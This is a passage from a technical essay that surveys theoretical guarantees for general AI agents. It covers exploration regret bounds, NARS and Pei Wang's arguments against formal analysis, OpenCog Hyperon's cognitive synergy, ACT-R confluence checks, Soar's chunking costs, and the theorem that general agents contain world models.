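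They fix this by making the bonus proportional to the *square root* of the information, multiplied by the range of possible future rewards and a logarithmic factor. The designer needs to know the numbers of states and actions, the length of the run and the range of rewards, but not the true probabilities or which action is best. If the agent groups observations into states accurately, regret then grows roughly with the square root of time.

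So this kind of tuning requires only knowledge the agent already has. For a fixed goal, though, it brings no advantage over Bayes-UCBVI, an established method whose exploration bonus depends on the agent's uncertainty about future reward. If an action can lead to 25 different states, the tuned agent's regret bound is about five times that of Bayes-UCBVI. Curiosity does help when an adversary sets new goals in response to the agent's data. Bayes-UCBVI's regret can then grow almost in proportion to the number of episodes, while a tuned agent's regret still grows with the square root of that number.

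The tuned agent also ignores the gallery, but because it has no bonus for learning how often each picture appears, not because of the square root. If the designer added one, even a square-root bonus would lead the agent into the gallery whenever its weight was above about 0.33. Li and colleagues' condition doesn't prevent this either. Their theorems don't cover the gallery, but their formula would put the minimum weight at 0.1/0.84, or 0.12, which is exactly where the agent starts to prefer the gallery. A designer can avoid the problem by leaving the pictures out of what the agent is curious about, but has to know in advance that they don't matter.

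An agent without that knowledge has to learn which observations to group together. Joint-embedding models don't predict pixels, so they give an agent no reason to seek out pictures, but they can group observations wrongly. Kandemir and Çelikok describe two states that need different actions and follow each other at random. If the agent groups these states separately, it has to predict a random label at nearly every step. Merging them avoids this, so an agent that picks the grouping with the most predictable labels merges them, and its regret grows linearly with time.

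GOLF compares groupings by how well they predict reward, so it doesn't make this mistake. But its regret is independent of the number of pictures only if it is told which observations belong together. If every grouping is possible at the start, its regret bound grows with the square root of the number of states, and no agent can avoid that growth in the worst case. In that case, making the collection 100 times as large increases GOLF's regret about tenfold, whereas the curious agent's regret grows about 100-fold even when it is told the right grouping.

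## NARS and the case against formal analysis

The guarantees described so far all start from a class of problems and a fixed procedure for dealing with them. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, thinks this is the wrong starting point for AGI. Since the early 1990s he has developed the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), on the premise that intelligence is the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources.

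In *Computation and Intelligence in Problem Solving*, Wang gives "insufficient" a definite meaning. The system has a fixed capacity, every task comes with time pressure, and users may tell it or ask it anything its language can express. New information can therefore contradict the system's existing beliefs, and the system seldom has time to consult everything relevant.

### Evidence as two numbers

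NARS stores its beliefs as sentences in a formal language called Narsese, such as "swan → white thing", which means that swans are white things. Each belief has two numbers, which Xu (2026), in *Anti-Goal Reasoning*, defines as

frequency f = w⁺ / w

confidence c = w / (w + k),

where w⁺ is the amount of positive evidence, w is the total amount of evidence, and k is a constant, usually 1. Confidence grows with the evidence but never reaches 1, so every belief stays open to revision.

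Suppose NARS has evidence about swans from two lakes, with no bird counted twice. To revise its belief, it adds up the evidence:

| Evidence | White | Total | Frequency | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lake | 8 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Second lake | 1 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Both lakes | 9 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.94 |

Confidence rises even though the lakes disagree, because it measures only how stable the frequency would be under new evidence. One more swan would move the frequency to 0.56 or 0.63, depending on its colour. The gap between those values is 1/16, which is 1 minus the confidence.

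NARS also derives new beliefs from old ones. In a deduction, the new frequency is the product of the premises' frequencies, and the new confidence is the product of their frequencies and confidences. *DriftScript* (Brady, 2026) gives an example in which "robins are birds" and "birds are animals", each with frequency 1 and confidence 0.9, lead to "robins are animals" with confidence 0.81. A chain of ten such links would end with a confidence of 0.35. Other rules produce guesses, such as generalising from "ravens are birds" and "ravens are black" to "birds are black".

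### Solving problems case by case

*Case-by-Case Problem Solving* (Wang, 2008) describes how NARS works in short cycles. In each cycle, the system picks a concept, then a task and a belief that involve it, and applies an inference rule to the pair. The results become new tasks. The system picks at random, with chances proportional to each item's priority, so a task with priority 0.8 gets on average twice as many cycles as one with priority 0.4. It then adjusts the priorities according to how useful the step was. Priorities also fade over time, and when memory is full, the system deletes the items with the lowest priority.

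NARS reports the best answer it has found so far and usually keeps looking, so a question may get several answers, each better than the last. NARS may also drop a question from memory before finding any answer. It treats the same question more thoroughly when it is idle than when it is busy. It usually answers a repeated question sooner, because the beliefs that helped the first time now have a higher priority.

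Wang calls the way NARS works case-by-case problem solving. A sorting program applies the same algorithm to every list, but NARS has no fixed sequence of steps for a type of problem. The sequence forms as the system runs, depending on what it has learned and what other tasks need its processing time. Wang still recommends an ordinary algorithm wherever one is known and there are enough computing resources to run it.

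### Why Wang rejects logic and computation theory as foundations

*Selected Papers of Pei Wang* lists separate papers in which Wang argues that mathematical logic, computation theory and probability theory cannot be the foundation of AGI. He objects to the first two mainly because they come from mathematics, where a problem-solver can assume it has enough knowledge and time.

A mathematical system starts with axioms that stay true and uses rules that derive only true conclusions from them. In NARS, new evidence can change any belief, some rules produce only guesses, and beliefs may contradict each other. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that no machine can equal a human mind. Wang replies in *Three Fundamental Misconceptions of Artificial Intelligence* that the theorem doesn't apply directly to a system like NARS.

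Complexity theory treats a problem as a set of instances, looks for an algorithm that solves all of them, and expresses its running time as a function of the instance's size. Worst-case complexity does not apply to NARS, because the time it spends on a question depends on the system's history and current load, and there is no final state that marks the end of a run. Wang instead guarantees that a hard problem will not paralyse the system, because the problem's priority gradually falls while it keeps some chance of being solved.

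The physicist Roger Penrose objected that a changing procedure and the fixed rules for changing it together form one algorithm. Wang replies that this algorithm solves a different problem. A program may follow an algorithm for learning to diagnose faults without having one for diagnosing them, because it can diagnose the same fault differently next month. He also rejects the idea that each occurrence of a problem has its own algorithm, because nobody could write that algorithm down beforehand and the system might never repeat it.

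### How far the argument goes

Wang concedes that each inference step is an ordinary computation. He also concedes that NARS as a whole is equivalent to a Turing machine if its input is everything it receives over its life and its output is everything it reports. He denies only that "computation" describes the level between these two, where the system works on a task.

These concessions are enough for the limits of computability to apply. For NARS in any state, with any fixed schedule of further input, somebody could write a program that simulates NARS being asked whether that same program halts. After a million simulated cycles, the program would do the opposite of NARS's best answer so far, so the real NARS would be wrong at that point or have no answer. A different history might change its answer, but somebody could write another program to defeat NARS with that history.

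Wang's example of going beyond algorithms is a procedure that reports that a program doesn't halt, then runs the program and changes the report if it halts. But computability theory already covers such procedures, because the answer is limit computable, like Kolmogorov complexity.

A dependence on history doesn't rule out a mathematical analysis of performance either. The lever-pullers' choices also depend on everything that happened earlier, and regret bounds cover them by averaging over possible runs. For NARS, suppose a question gets one cycle in ten, and in one in twenty of those cycles the system picks the belief that answers it. The average wait is 200 cycles, with a 5% chance of waiting more than 600. If the system is busier and the question gets only one cycle in a hundred, the average wait rises to 2,000 cycles and the chance of waiting more than 600 rises to 74%. Real priorities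 change after every step, so an exact calculation would be much harder, but a researcher could estimate the average wait and the chance of a long one by running many copies of NARS with different histories.

Standard statistics also applies to some of the system's beliefs. Brady's engine, a version of NARS, decides whether to act by combining the two numbers into an expectation, c(f − 0.5) + 0.5. With k = 1, this equals

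(w⁺ + ½) / (w + 1),

which is the estimate a Bayesian statistician would get by starting with half an imaginary case on each side. If the cases are independent and the true chance is fixed, the estimate is typically off by no more than about 0.005 after 10,000 cases.

Wang would probably answer that averages over histories are the wrong thing to measure. He writes that NARS's solutions to a repeated problem do not form a probability distribution, and that predicting them would take full knowledge of the system's past and near future. He could add that nobody knows what an open system will be asked, so any distribution over histories is arbitrary. He also considers a whole life the wrong scale. When people call human thinking non-algorithmic, he argues, they mean that it changes with experience, not that a person who relived the same life would act differently.

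The point about repeated problems is fair for a single system, because each attempt changes the memory it uses in the next. But researchers can still experiment on many copies that start in the same state. Brady ran 12 programs through the same engine, each in two notations, and the two versions of each program gave byte-identical output, as one would expect if the same history leads to the same behaviour.

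The objection that any distribution is arbitrary is stronger. A guarantee for NARS would hold only for the histories the analyst had assumed, though every guarantee must assume some class of environments. If the class included all histories, no useful guarantee about answers would be possible, because a stream of urgent tasks could always push a question out of memory. Wang is therefore right about the worst case, but that doesn't rule out results about narrower classes or averages.

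Wang also needs such results to support his own claims. He says that NARS gives better answers when it spends more time, and that its performance degrades gracefully as problems get harder and its knowledge grows. Both claims are about performance over many histories. His guarantee against paralysis is too weak to support them, since a system that dropped every question would satisfy it.

### A paradox in goal reasoning

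Wang does not reject formal methods as such. *A General Theory of Intelligence* calls formalisation "absolutely necessary" for research, and Wang accepts that an axiomatic theory can describe a reasoning system from outside, even if the system's own beliefs are not axioms.

In July 2026, Xu used this kind of analysis to find a flaw in how NARS researchers usually represent avoidance. If an action leads to something the system wants, the system should want to take the action. The usual way to tell NARS to avoid being hurt was to give it "not hurt" as a goal. Suppose it also has two beliefs, each with confidence 0.99:

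- If a light is on, pressing a button leads to hurt (frequency 0.7).
- Pressing the button leads to no hurt (frequency 0.9).

A sensible agent would not press when the light is on and would have no reason to press when it is off. But NARS treats the second belief as a reason to press, because pressing appears to achieve the goal "not hurt". It may press even when the light is on, since 0.9 is greater than 0.7.

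Xu traces the paradox to an ambiguity in the goal "not hurt". Wanting an event means believing that it leads to the system's desired state. The goal can therefore mean that the absence of hurt leads to that state, which makes the absence something to pursue, or that hurt leads to the opposite state, which only makes hurt something to avoid.

His repair gives avoidance its own type of sentence, the anti-goal. Anything that leads to an anti-goal becomes an anti-goal too. For active prevention, he adds an operation called "prevent", which requires comparing what happens with and without the preventing condition. If a room overheats with the fan off but not with it on, the system can conclude that the fan prevents overheating. It could not conclude this just from observing that the room doesn't overheat while the fan is on.

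Xu tested the repair in four simple cases, each lasting 160 cycles. For the first 80, the system tried both pressing and not pressing. It then correctly pressed when pressing brought food or prevented hurt, and refrained when pressing caused hurt or prevented food.

None of these cases recreates the original conflict, but Xu's formulas can be applied to it. "No hurt" with frequency 0.9 is the same as "hurt" with frequency 0.1, so the second belief now gives only a very weak anti-goal against pressing. His rules also let the system convert this into a goal to press, with frequency 0.9 and a confidence of about 0.10, compared with 0.88 under the old convention. When the light is on, the reason not to press has a confidence of about 0.48 and outweighs this goal. When the light is off, the mistaken reason to press remains, but is much weaker. Its expectation is 0.54, so an engine like Brady's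 would refrain from pressing only if its threshold for acting were higher than that.

### Running translated problems

*From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (Gabriel and Wang, April 2026) takes a more empirical approach. It presents a benchmark of 1,000 reasoning problems in English, each with a translation into formal logic and a correct answer of true, false or uncertain. 400 of the problems take one or two steps of reasoning, 300 take three to five, and 300 take six to nine. The standard split has 800 problems for training and 200 for testing.

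A compiler turns the logic into Narsese, and a NARS implementation called OpenNARS for Applications (ONA) runs the result. ONA processes the premises for 20 cycles before it receives the question. An answer with a frequency of at least 0.50 counts as true, and one with a frequency of at most 0.05 counts as false. Anything in between counts as uncertain, as does a failure to answer.

Gabriel and Wang kept a problem only if ONA's answer matched the correct one, so ONA gets all 1,000 problems right. They don't report how many they dropped, so the benchmark doesn't show how well NARS reasons. It is mainly meant to test whether other systems, such as language models, can translate English into Narsese that ONA can use. Gabriel and Wang also trained a small language model to predict the answers directly and call its behaviour encouraging, but they give no accuracy figures.

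A matching answer doesn't guarantee a faithful translation either. The compiler turns "if A, then B or C" into two rules, "if A, then B" and "if A, then C", so "Every guest drinks tea or coffee" would become the claim that every guest drinks both. The scoring also ignores confidence, and it treats a lack of time the same as a lack of evidence, since both can leave ONA without an answer. Gabriel and Wang acknowledge that different thresholds or numbers of cycles could change how many answers are uncertain.

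Even so, because the premises and the number of cycles were fixed, anyone can score the answers. The share of dropped problems at each level of difficulty would show how ONA's accuracy changes with the length of the reasoning. Running the problems again while other tasks compete for the same 20 cycles would measure the effect of load, which Wang gives as a reason such analysis cannot be done.

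## Architectures made of many modules: OpenCog Hyperon, Soar and ACT-R

Unlike NARS, which uses one system of inference for every task, OpenCog Hyperon combines several very different methods in the hope that one will succeed where another fails. It is the latest in a line of systems that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his colleagues have worked on since 1997. In *OpenCog Hyperon*, Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues (2023) describe it as a ground-up redesign of the earlier OpenCog. They believe it has the breadth to reach human-level AGI and beyond, and they doubt that large language models, or systems centred on them, can.

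### One graph, several processes

Hyperon keeps its knowledge in a large graph called the Atomspace. Unlike a link in an ordinary graph, which joins two nodes, a link in the Atomspace can join any number of nodes and other links. The graph can therefore store "Ann told Bob that the shop is shut" by linking Ann and Bob to the link that represents the shop being shut. Goertzel calls this kind of graph a metagraph. Hyperon's programming language, MeTTa, works directly on the graph. The graph can hold programs as well as facts, so one program can inspect or rewrite another.

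The main reasoning and learning processes come from the earlier OpenCog:

- Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) draws conclusions from uncertain statements.
- MOSES evolves small programs by varying the ones that work best.
- A pattern miner searches the graph for recurring patterns.
- Clustering and concept blending form new concepts from existing ones.
- ECAN, the attention system, spreads importance through the graph and so steers the other processes towards some items.

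Each method can run into a combinatorial explosion, in which the possibilities multiply too fast to search. Goertzel's answer is "cognitive synergy", in which the methods help each other when they get stuck. For example, the pattern miner, PLN and MOSES can all extend a pattern, but they search for extensions in different ways. If one makes no progress, it can pass the pattern to another.

### Measuring synergy

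Goertzel (2018), in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, defines a process as stuck when it sees no step that is likely to bring the system much closer to its goals. To measure this, he considers every pattern the process might bring about and multiplies four numbers between 0 and 1:

- how strongly the pattern goes with achieving the goals
- the confidence in that estimate
- the probability that the process will bring the pattern about with the resources it has
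- the confidence in that probability.

The degree of stuckness is 1 minus the largest product. If all four numbers are 0.9 for the best pattern, the product is 0.66 and the stuckness is 0.34. If the process has a 10% chance of producing that pattern and the other three numbers stay at 0.9, the stuckness rises to 0.93.

Two processes have synergy if, in many situations, exactly one of them is stuck. Suppose, for simplicity, that a process is either stuck or not. If only PLN is stuck in 30 of 100 situations and only MOSES is stuck in another 20, exactly one is stuck in 50.

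This definition measures whether the processes fail at different times, but not whether they help each other. A process that never gets stuck, paired with one that always does, would score 100%, although the second contributes nothing. A better measure would compare how often the system gets stuck when running both processes and when running each one alone, given the same total computing time. Goertzel comes close to this in his extension to three processes, where synergy means that the system would get stuck much more often when running any two of them than when running all three.

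### Three conjectures

The 2018 paper contains three conjectures and no theorem. One conjecture is that most operations in human-like thinking either merge two nodes into one that inherits the links of both, or split one node into two.

Goertzel also conjectures that two processes with high synergy can translate much of each other's work with little computation, in a way that keeps its structure but may lose detail. He expects exact translations that take so little computation to be much rarer. Processes that are too similar would get stuck in the same situations, while processes that are too different could not use each other's partial results.

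The remaining conjecture, which Goertzel states in the language of category theory, is about cost. If processes A and B have synergy, then often

cost of translating into B's terms + cost of B's step + cost of translating back ≪ cost of A's step.

In his example, the system has concluded that Bob is nice, and its goal is to conclude that Bob is helpful. If logical inference would take 40 units of computing, while evolutionary learning takes 5 and translating to and from it takes 2 each way, then using evolutionary learning takes only 9 units in total.

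These conjectures are plausible, but they use words such as "most", "often" and "likely", so no single counterexample could refute them. Goertzel thinks there are probably rigorous theorems close to the conjecture about translation. He calls his own arguments about synergy in OpenCog "hand-wavy" and considers them an early step.

### The general theory of 2021

In *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2021) tries to connect ideals such as AIXI with algorithms that can run on real computers. He defines a discrete decision system as one that, at each stage, has a state, chooses an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. This definition covers both AIXItl and ordinary planning algorithms.

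Goertzel then defines a narrower kind of decision system, called COFO, which looks for inputs that give some function a high value. It combines promising inputs to make new ones, which helps if such combinations are much more likely to be promising than inputs picked at random. He describes PLN, MOSES, pattern mining, clustering and ECAN in these terms. The definitions give the processes a common form but don't establish how well any of them works.

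Two of the theorems Goertzel uses come from a 2012 paper by other researchers. One gives conditions under which a greedy search, which keeps only the best candidate at each step, does as well as generating all the candidates and choosing at the end. Goertzel points out that the theorem doesn't hold if the function isn't convex, and that the function isn't convex in nearly all real applications of evolutionary programming. The other theorem covers dynamic programming, which builds the best solution to a problem from the best solutions to its parts.

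Another theorem, which Goertzel states without proof, is that a process can be implemented as a fold followed by an unfold if its operations are mutually associative, meaning that the grouping of the steps doesn't affect the result. Addition has this property, but subtraction doesn't, since (10 − 4) − 3 is 3 and 10 − (4 − 3) is 9. A fold works through a structure and combines its parts, as when adding up a list, and an unfold builds a structure step by step. The theorem describes a form the program can take, but doesn't establish whether its answers will be good. For PLN, mutual associativity seems to hold only if every rule can also run in reverse. Even reversible rules aren't enough once statements have probabilities attached, and Goertzel treats the theorem as a heuristic guide.

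The class of environments is also vague. Goertzel accepts that his algorithms are probably of very limited interest if performance is averaged over all computable goals and environments, because brute force would do better in many of them. He is interested in the narrower class that matters to humans, but he describes it partly as the environments where evolutionary search and clustering tend to beat brute force, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

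### What the developers have built and measured

Goertzel wrote in 2021 that the systems before Hyperon had been used in some practical applications and in many experiments meant more to build understanding than to achieve impressive results. The evidence for synergy was weaker. In 2018 he thought the synergy between clustering and blending was clear in concept, but nobody had yet studied it systematically in experiments.

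Hyperon's developers have built the MeTTa language, the Atomspace and software to make both run faster. The project's forum describes MORK, an engine that processes the graph in a computer's main memory, and MeTTaIL, which compiles MeTTa programs into a form that such engines can run efficiently. MORK's project page, *A blazing fast hypergraph processing kernel for Hyperon*, says the engine has the "potential" to speed up important uses by thousands to millions of times, which is a projection rather than a measurement. Even a millionfold speed-up would not end combinatorial explosions, because a search with ten choices at every step could look only six steps further in the same time.

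PRIMUS, the design that is supposed to run on this software, is unfinished. In *ActPC-Chem*, Goertzel (2024) writes that many aspects of it are "only partially specified" and that there is no single clear best way to start building it. He proposes a new learning method as a possible core and illustrates it with thought experiments about a robot bug.

A fairly simple experiment could test for synergy by giving PLN alone, MOSES alone and the two together the same problems and the same total computing time. If the pair solved more problems than either alone, researchers could repeat the test while preventing the two from sharing partial results, to see whether the gain came from cooperation or just from having two methods.

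### Why sound parts can make an unsound whole

Even if researchers proved that each process works well alone, this would not prove that the system works. For example, suppose one module controls a number x and another controls a number y. At every step, x moves halfway towards 3y, and y moves halfway towards x:

new x = x/2 + 3y/2

new y = y/2 + x/2.

Each module is stable when the other module's number is fixed. If y stays at 1, x halves its distance from 3 at every step, and if x stays at 1, y halves its distance from 1. But if both start at 1 and update together, x goes to 2, 2.5, 3.5 and 4.75. Both numbers soon grow by a factor of about 1.37 per step, and x reaches about 31 after 10 steps and about 700 after 20.

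The loop between the modules causes the growth. The first module's target is 3y and the second's is x, so a change is multiplied by 3 × 1 = 3 each time it goes round the loop. If g is this product, the long-run growth factor per step is (1 + √g)/2, which is below 1 only if g is below 1. If the first module's target were y/2 instead, g would be 1/2, and both numbers would shrink to about 85% of their size at each step and settle at zero. Proving that the whole system settles therefore requires showing that g is below 1, which neither module's own guarantee establishes.

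Hyperon's design contains a loop of this general kind. ECAN directs the other processes towards important items, and those processes raise the importance of the items they use. Goertzel describes ECAN's values as adding up to a fixed total, which would prevent runaway growth but would not make every module reach its target. Suppose one module's target is for x to be 3 times y, and the other's is for x to equal y. If x and y were rescaled to a fixed total after each step, x would settle at about 1.73 times y.

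Goertzel reports that his results about folds and unfolds assume that the graph stays the same while a process runs. If another process changes the graph in the meantime, the first is no longer guaranteed to come close to the best decision. For example, suppose a planner is choosing whether to go from home to a shop by way of the bridge or the station. Both are 2 km from home, and the planner has stored the remaining distances as 3 km from the bridge and 4 km from the station. While it compares the routes, another process records that roadworks have raised the distance from the bridge to 10 km. The planner still uses the old figure and chooses the bridge, so the trip is 12 km instead of 6.

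Goertzel calls this "a serious limitation", though he thinks such changes are often too small to matter. Synergy depends on processes sharing partial results through the same graph, so the more they help each other this way, the less likely the graph is to stay unchanged. Separate theorems about LeCun's perception module and world model leave a similar gap.

### Checking whether ACT-R's rules interfere

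Local checks can sometimes guarantee something about the whole system, as in ACT-R, an architecture psychologists use to model human thinking. ACT-R stores knowledge in small data structures called chunks and has a fixed set of buffers, each holding at most one chunk. If-then rules test the buffers and then change them. In a model of a child learning to count, one buffer might hold the current number, 3, and another the fact that 4 follows 3. A rule then changes the current number to 4 and starts a memory search for the number after 4.

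In *An Operational Semantics for the Cognitive Architecture ACT-R*, Gall and Frühwirth (2017) define exactly which steps an ACT-R model can take. They argue that ACT-R had a well-defined psychological theory but no formal description of its computation, and that its implementations were full of technical quirks. In their definition, a state includes the stored chunks, the chunk in each buffer and any delay before that chunk becomes available. The version they use for analysis leaves out the timing of steps, the activation levels that affect memory, and how ACT-R chooses between rules that apply at the same time.

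They also translate ACT-R models into Constraint Handling Rules, a programming language that already has tools for formal analysis. They prove that the translation is sound and complete, so the translated program can take exactly the steps that the model can.

This makes it possible to check for confluence, which means that the order in which rules fire doesn't affect the final result. Suppose a model has two rules:

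- If a light is on and no response has been chosen, choose left.
- If a tone sounds and no response has been chosen, choose right.

Each rule works well alone, but when the light and the tone occur together, the response depends on which rule fires first. *A Decidable Confluence Test for Cognitive Models in ACT-R* (Gall and Frühwirth, 2017) describes a test that would find this conflict. For each pair of rules, the test constructs a general state in which both apply, fires each rule separately, and checks whether the two results can still lead to the same state. A model with 20 rules has 210 pairs, counting each rule paired with itself. The test always reaches an answer and identifies the rules that interfere.

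The test applies only to models that always stop. Suppose a model can move back and forth between states A and B, and can also stop with answer 1 from A or answer 2 from B. After moving from A to B, it can still go back and stop with answer 1, and after moving from B to A, it can still go back and stop with answer 2. A check of single moves therefore finds no conflict, even though the model can end with either answer. This cannot happen if a model always stops, so checking the pairs is enough for such models.

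A model that passes the test will give the same final result whichever rules ACT-R selects, but that result may be wrong. For example, a model that always answers 8 when asked for 3 + 4 passes. The test also doesn't predict reaction times, because the analysis leaves out timing. Failing the test doesn't always mean the model is faulty. Modellers often include competing strategies on purpose, and ACT-R may in practice always select the same one.

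### Soar's expensive chunks

Soar, which researchers use mainly to build AI agents, learns new rules from its own problem-solving. When it can't determine what to do next, it creates a subgoal and works on that. As Laird explains, it then combines the steps that led to the result into one new rule, so that next time it can skip the subgoal. Soar researchers traditionally call this rule a chunk, although in ACT-R a chunk is an item of data.

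Milind Tambe, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom showed in 1990 that a learned rule can make Soar slower even though it reduces the number of steps. Before a rule can fire, Soar has to find a combination of items in working memory that fits all the rule's conditions. Suppose Soar has learned to take the first road if four roads in a row lead from the start to the goal. If 100 roads leave every place, there are 100⁴, or 10⁸, sequences of four roads to consider. At a million sequences a second, this takes 100 seconds. If the original search took 1,000 steps of a millisecond each, the rule replaces one second of work with 100 seconds. Soar may also have to repeat some of the matching whenever the roads in working memory change, even if the rule never fires.

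Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom addressed this by restricting what working memory can represent. Each attribute of an object may have only one value, so a place can no longer have 100 values for "road", but it could have separate attributes such as "road 1" and "road 2". A rule then has to name the road it follows at each place, so each condition has at most one candidate. Checking four conditions takes four lookups instead of up to 10⁸.

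The original rule covered every four-road route to the goal, but each new rule covers only routes with one particular sequence of road numbers, such as 3, 17, 8 and 52. Covering everything the original did would take up to 10⁸ such rules. The agent learns only the rules it needs, but until it has learned them, it has to solve more problems from scratch.

ACT-R avoids most of this problem because a condition about a buffer has only one chunk to test. But Laird points out that ACT-R's small working memory forces agents to store intermediate results in long-term memory and retrieve them later. Soar doesn't limit the size of its working memory. It can forget learned rules that it rarely uses, but this doesn't help when a useful rule takes a lot of computation to match.

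### What Laird's comparison leaves to experiment

Laird's comparison shows that Soar and ACT-R are very similar in structure. In both, an agent repeatedly selects and carries out one internal action. It learns how to act by adjusting the estimated usefulness of existing rules and by combining several steps into a new rule.

Soar and ACT-R also separate an agent's knowledge from the statistics that the architecture keeps about it, such as how recently the agent used a fact. The agent's rules cannot read or change these statistics directly, but the agent can influence them, for example by rehearsing a fact. Laird suggests that it may make sense to let agents read the statistics but not change them. An agent could then tell how reliable a memory is likely to be, but it would also have to know or learn what the statistics mean.

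Despite the similarities, nobody can automatically convert programs from one architecture to the other. Laird considers working memory perhaps the most fundamental difference. Soar also builds each action from several rules that propose, evaluate and apply it, while an ACT-R action is a single rule. Soar can therefore detect what kind of knowledge is missing and create a subgoal to find it, which makes planning easier.

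These conclusions are about the designs, and Laird reports no experiments comparing how well the two perform. Researchers may also change a design to fit data. Soar normally uses a new rule as soon as it has learned it, while ACT-R has to learn the same rule several times before using it. When Laird's group tried to model human learning closely, they had to modify Soar so that it also needed repetition.

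Laird leaves open whether a hybrid could work if it combined Soar's way of building actions with a small working memory like ACT-R's, and perhaps one extra buffer for recording what the agent is stuck on. Researchers would have to build it to find out whether it can still plan as well as Soar and whether it matches human limits. Building it could also show how much of Soar's planning depends on its unlimited working memory, which allows Soar to learn chunks that are slow to match.

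## Theorems meant to hold for any architecture

Laird compares Soar and ACT-R component by component. Other researchers leave the components unspecified and try to prove theorems about every agent that performs well enough, or every agent that learns from data.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model, whatever its design. The result bears on an old dispute about whether an intelligent machine needs an internal model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that it doesn't, because the world is its own best model and the machine can simply react to it.

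### Environments, goals and failure rates

The theorem covers environments with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent always sees the current state, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action, with probabilities that never change. The agent must also be able to get from any state to any other. This excludes environments where an agent can do something irreversible, such as entering the trap in Kosoy's example.

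A simple goal is to reach a certain state, or to take a certain action in that state, now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence or a set of alternatives. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a fixed series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

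The agent can be any rule that maps a goal and the history so far to an action, as long as it doesn't choose at random. It has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal of depth up to n,

chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × the best achievable chance.

If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, an agent with δ = 0.1 has to succeed at least 72% of the time.

### Reading a model off an agent's choices

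Suppose a robot can push a door that opens 30% of the time, and we want to find out whether the robot's behaviour reflects this number. We ask it either to raise its left arm and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or to raise its right arm and then have the door open more than k times in ten pushes. The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so it can only bet on the more likely result, and the arm it raises shows which result it bet on.

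| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | more than k |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | more than k |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | at most k |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | at most k |

As k increases, a perfect agent switches to "at most k" at k = 3, which gives the correct probability, 3/10. An agent with δ = 0.1 must switch at the same point, because switching at k = 2 would give it a 38% success rate and it needs at least 0.9 × 62%, or 56%. An agent with δ = 0.5 could switch at 2, 3 or 4, so we would estimate a probability between 0.2 and 0.4.

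Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives a full table of transition probabilities, which is what Richens and colleagues mean by a world model. Each push adds two sub-goals (getting to the door and pushing it, then seeing the required result), and raising an arm adds one, so a goal with N pushes has depth 2N + 1.

They prove that if the true probability is p, the estimate is off by at most

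√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For the door with δ = 0.1, the error bound is 0.15 at depth 21 (ten pushes) and 0.015 at depth 2,001 (a thousand pushes), so making the depth about a hundred times greater makes the bound ten times smaller. Greater depth can also make up for unreliability. At depth 2,001, even an agent with only 1% of the best achievable chance of success must get the door's probability right to within 0.145.

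The bound is much weaker for rare events. If something happens once in a thousand tries, the bound at depth 21 is 0.011, about ten times the probability, so an agent could treat the event as impossible and still meet the standard. To guarantee an error of at most half the true value, the agent would have to handle goals of depth about 8,900.

The condition on the agent also covers unusual goals, such as making a door open at most three times in ten. A robot could be excellent at useful work and still do badly at such goals. Richens and colleagues point out that their proof uses only a small set of these goals, and they think other sets of simple tasks would probably work too, but they haven't shown that ordinary tasks would.

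### Experiments with 20 states

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps, then estimated the world's transition probabilities from the agents' choices alone. For agents trained on 500 steps, the average error was 0.171 with goals up to depth 10 and 0.155 with goals up to depth 600. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, it was 0.066 at a maximum depth of 10, 0.032 at 100 and 0.031 at 600. Going beyond depth 100 hardly helped, probably because most of the remaining error was in the agents' beliefs about the world.

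Every agent failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no useful bound for any of them. The estimates were still fairly accurate, and they were more accurate for agents that could handle deeper goals well on average. Accuracy improved with depth at about the rate the theorem would suggest. This matters because a real agent is unlikely to meet a standard that allows no exceptions.

However, every agent in the experiment built an explicit world model and planned with it. The results show that the method can recover a model from an agent that has one. The experiment didn't include the kind of agent Brooks had in mind, which reacts without building a model.

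### Why agents with immediate goals escape

Suppose two buttons each light a lamp with the same unknown probability. If the goal is for the lamp to be on at the next step, an agent that always presses the left button does as well as possible, whether that probability is 0.01 or 0.99. The agent doesn't need to know the probability, and its choices reveal nothing about it. If the left button were better, the agent's choice would reveal that, but not how good either button was.

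Richens and colleagues prove that this holds in general. Even if an agent is perfect at every goal that must be met immediately after its first action, we can't use its behaviour to bound any single transition probability. The door robot's behaviour reveals more because its first action commits it to a bet about what happens later.

### What "contains" means

The theorem shows that an agent's behaviour, across all the goals we could give it, determines the transition probabilities. It doesn't show that the agent has a separate component for them, uses them to plan or knows them in any deeper sense. A huge lookup table with the right action for every goal and history would also contain a world model in this sense.

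Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no model-free path to general agents, and that this is a reason to build explicit world models, as LeCun proposes. The first conclusion is fair if "model-free" means that the agent never picks up the information in a world model. The second is less convincing, because a network trained only to choose actions, with no world-model component, would also contain a model if it met the theorem's standard. The theorem therefore doesn't favour either design.

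The model may also leave out what causes what. Suppose a fan and a light always come on in the same step. An agent can predict this, and achieve any goal that involves them, without knowing whether the fan's circuit powers the light or the other way round. But if somebody unplugged the fan, the agent would need that knowledge to predict whether the light would still come on. Richens and colleagues combine their theorem with a 2024 result by Richens and Everitt to argue that adapting to a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

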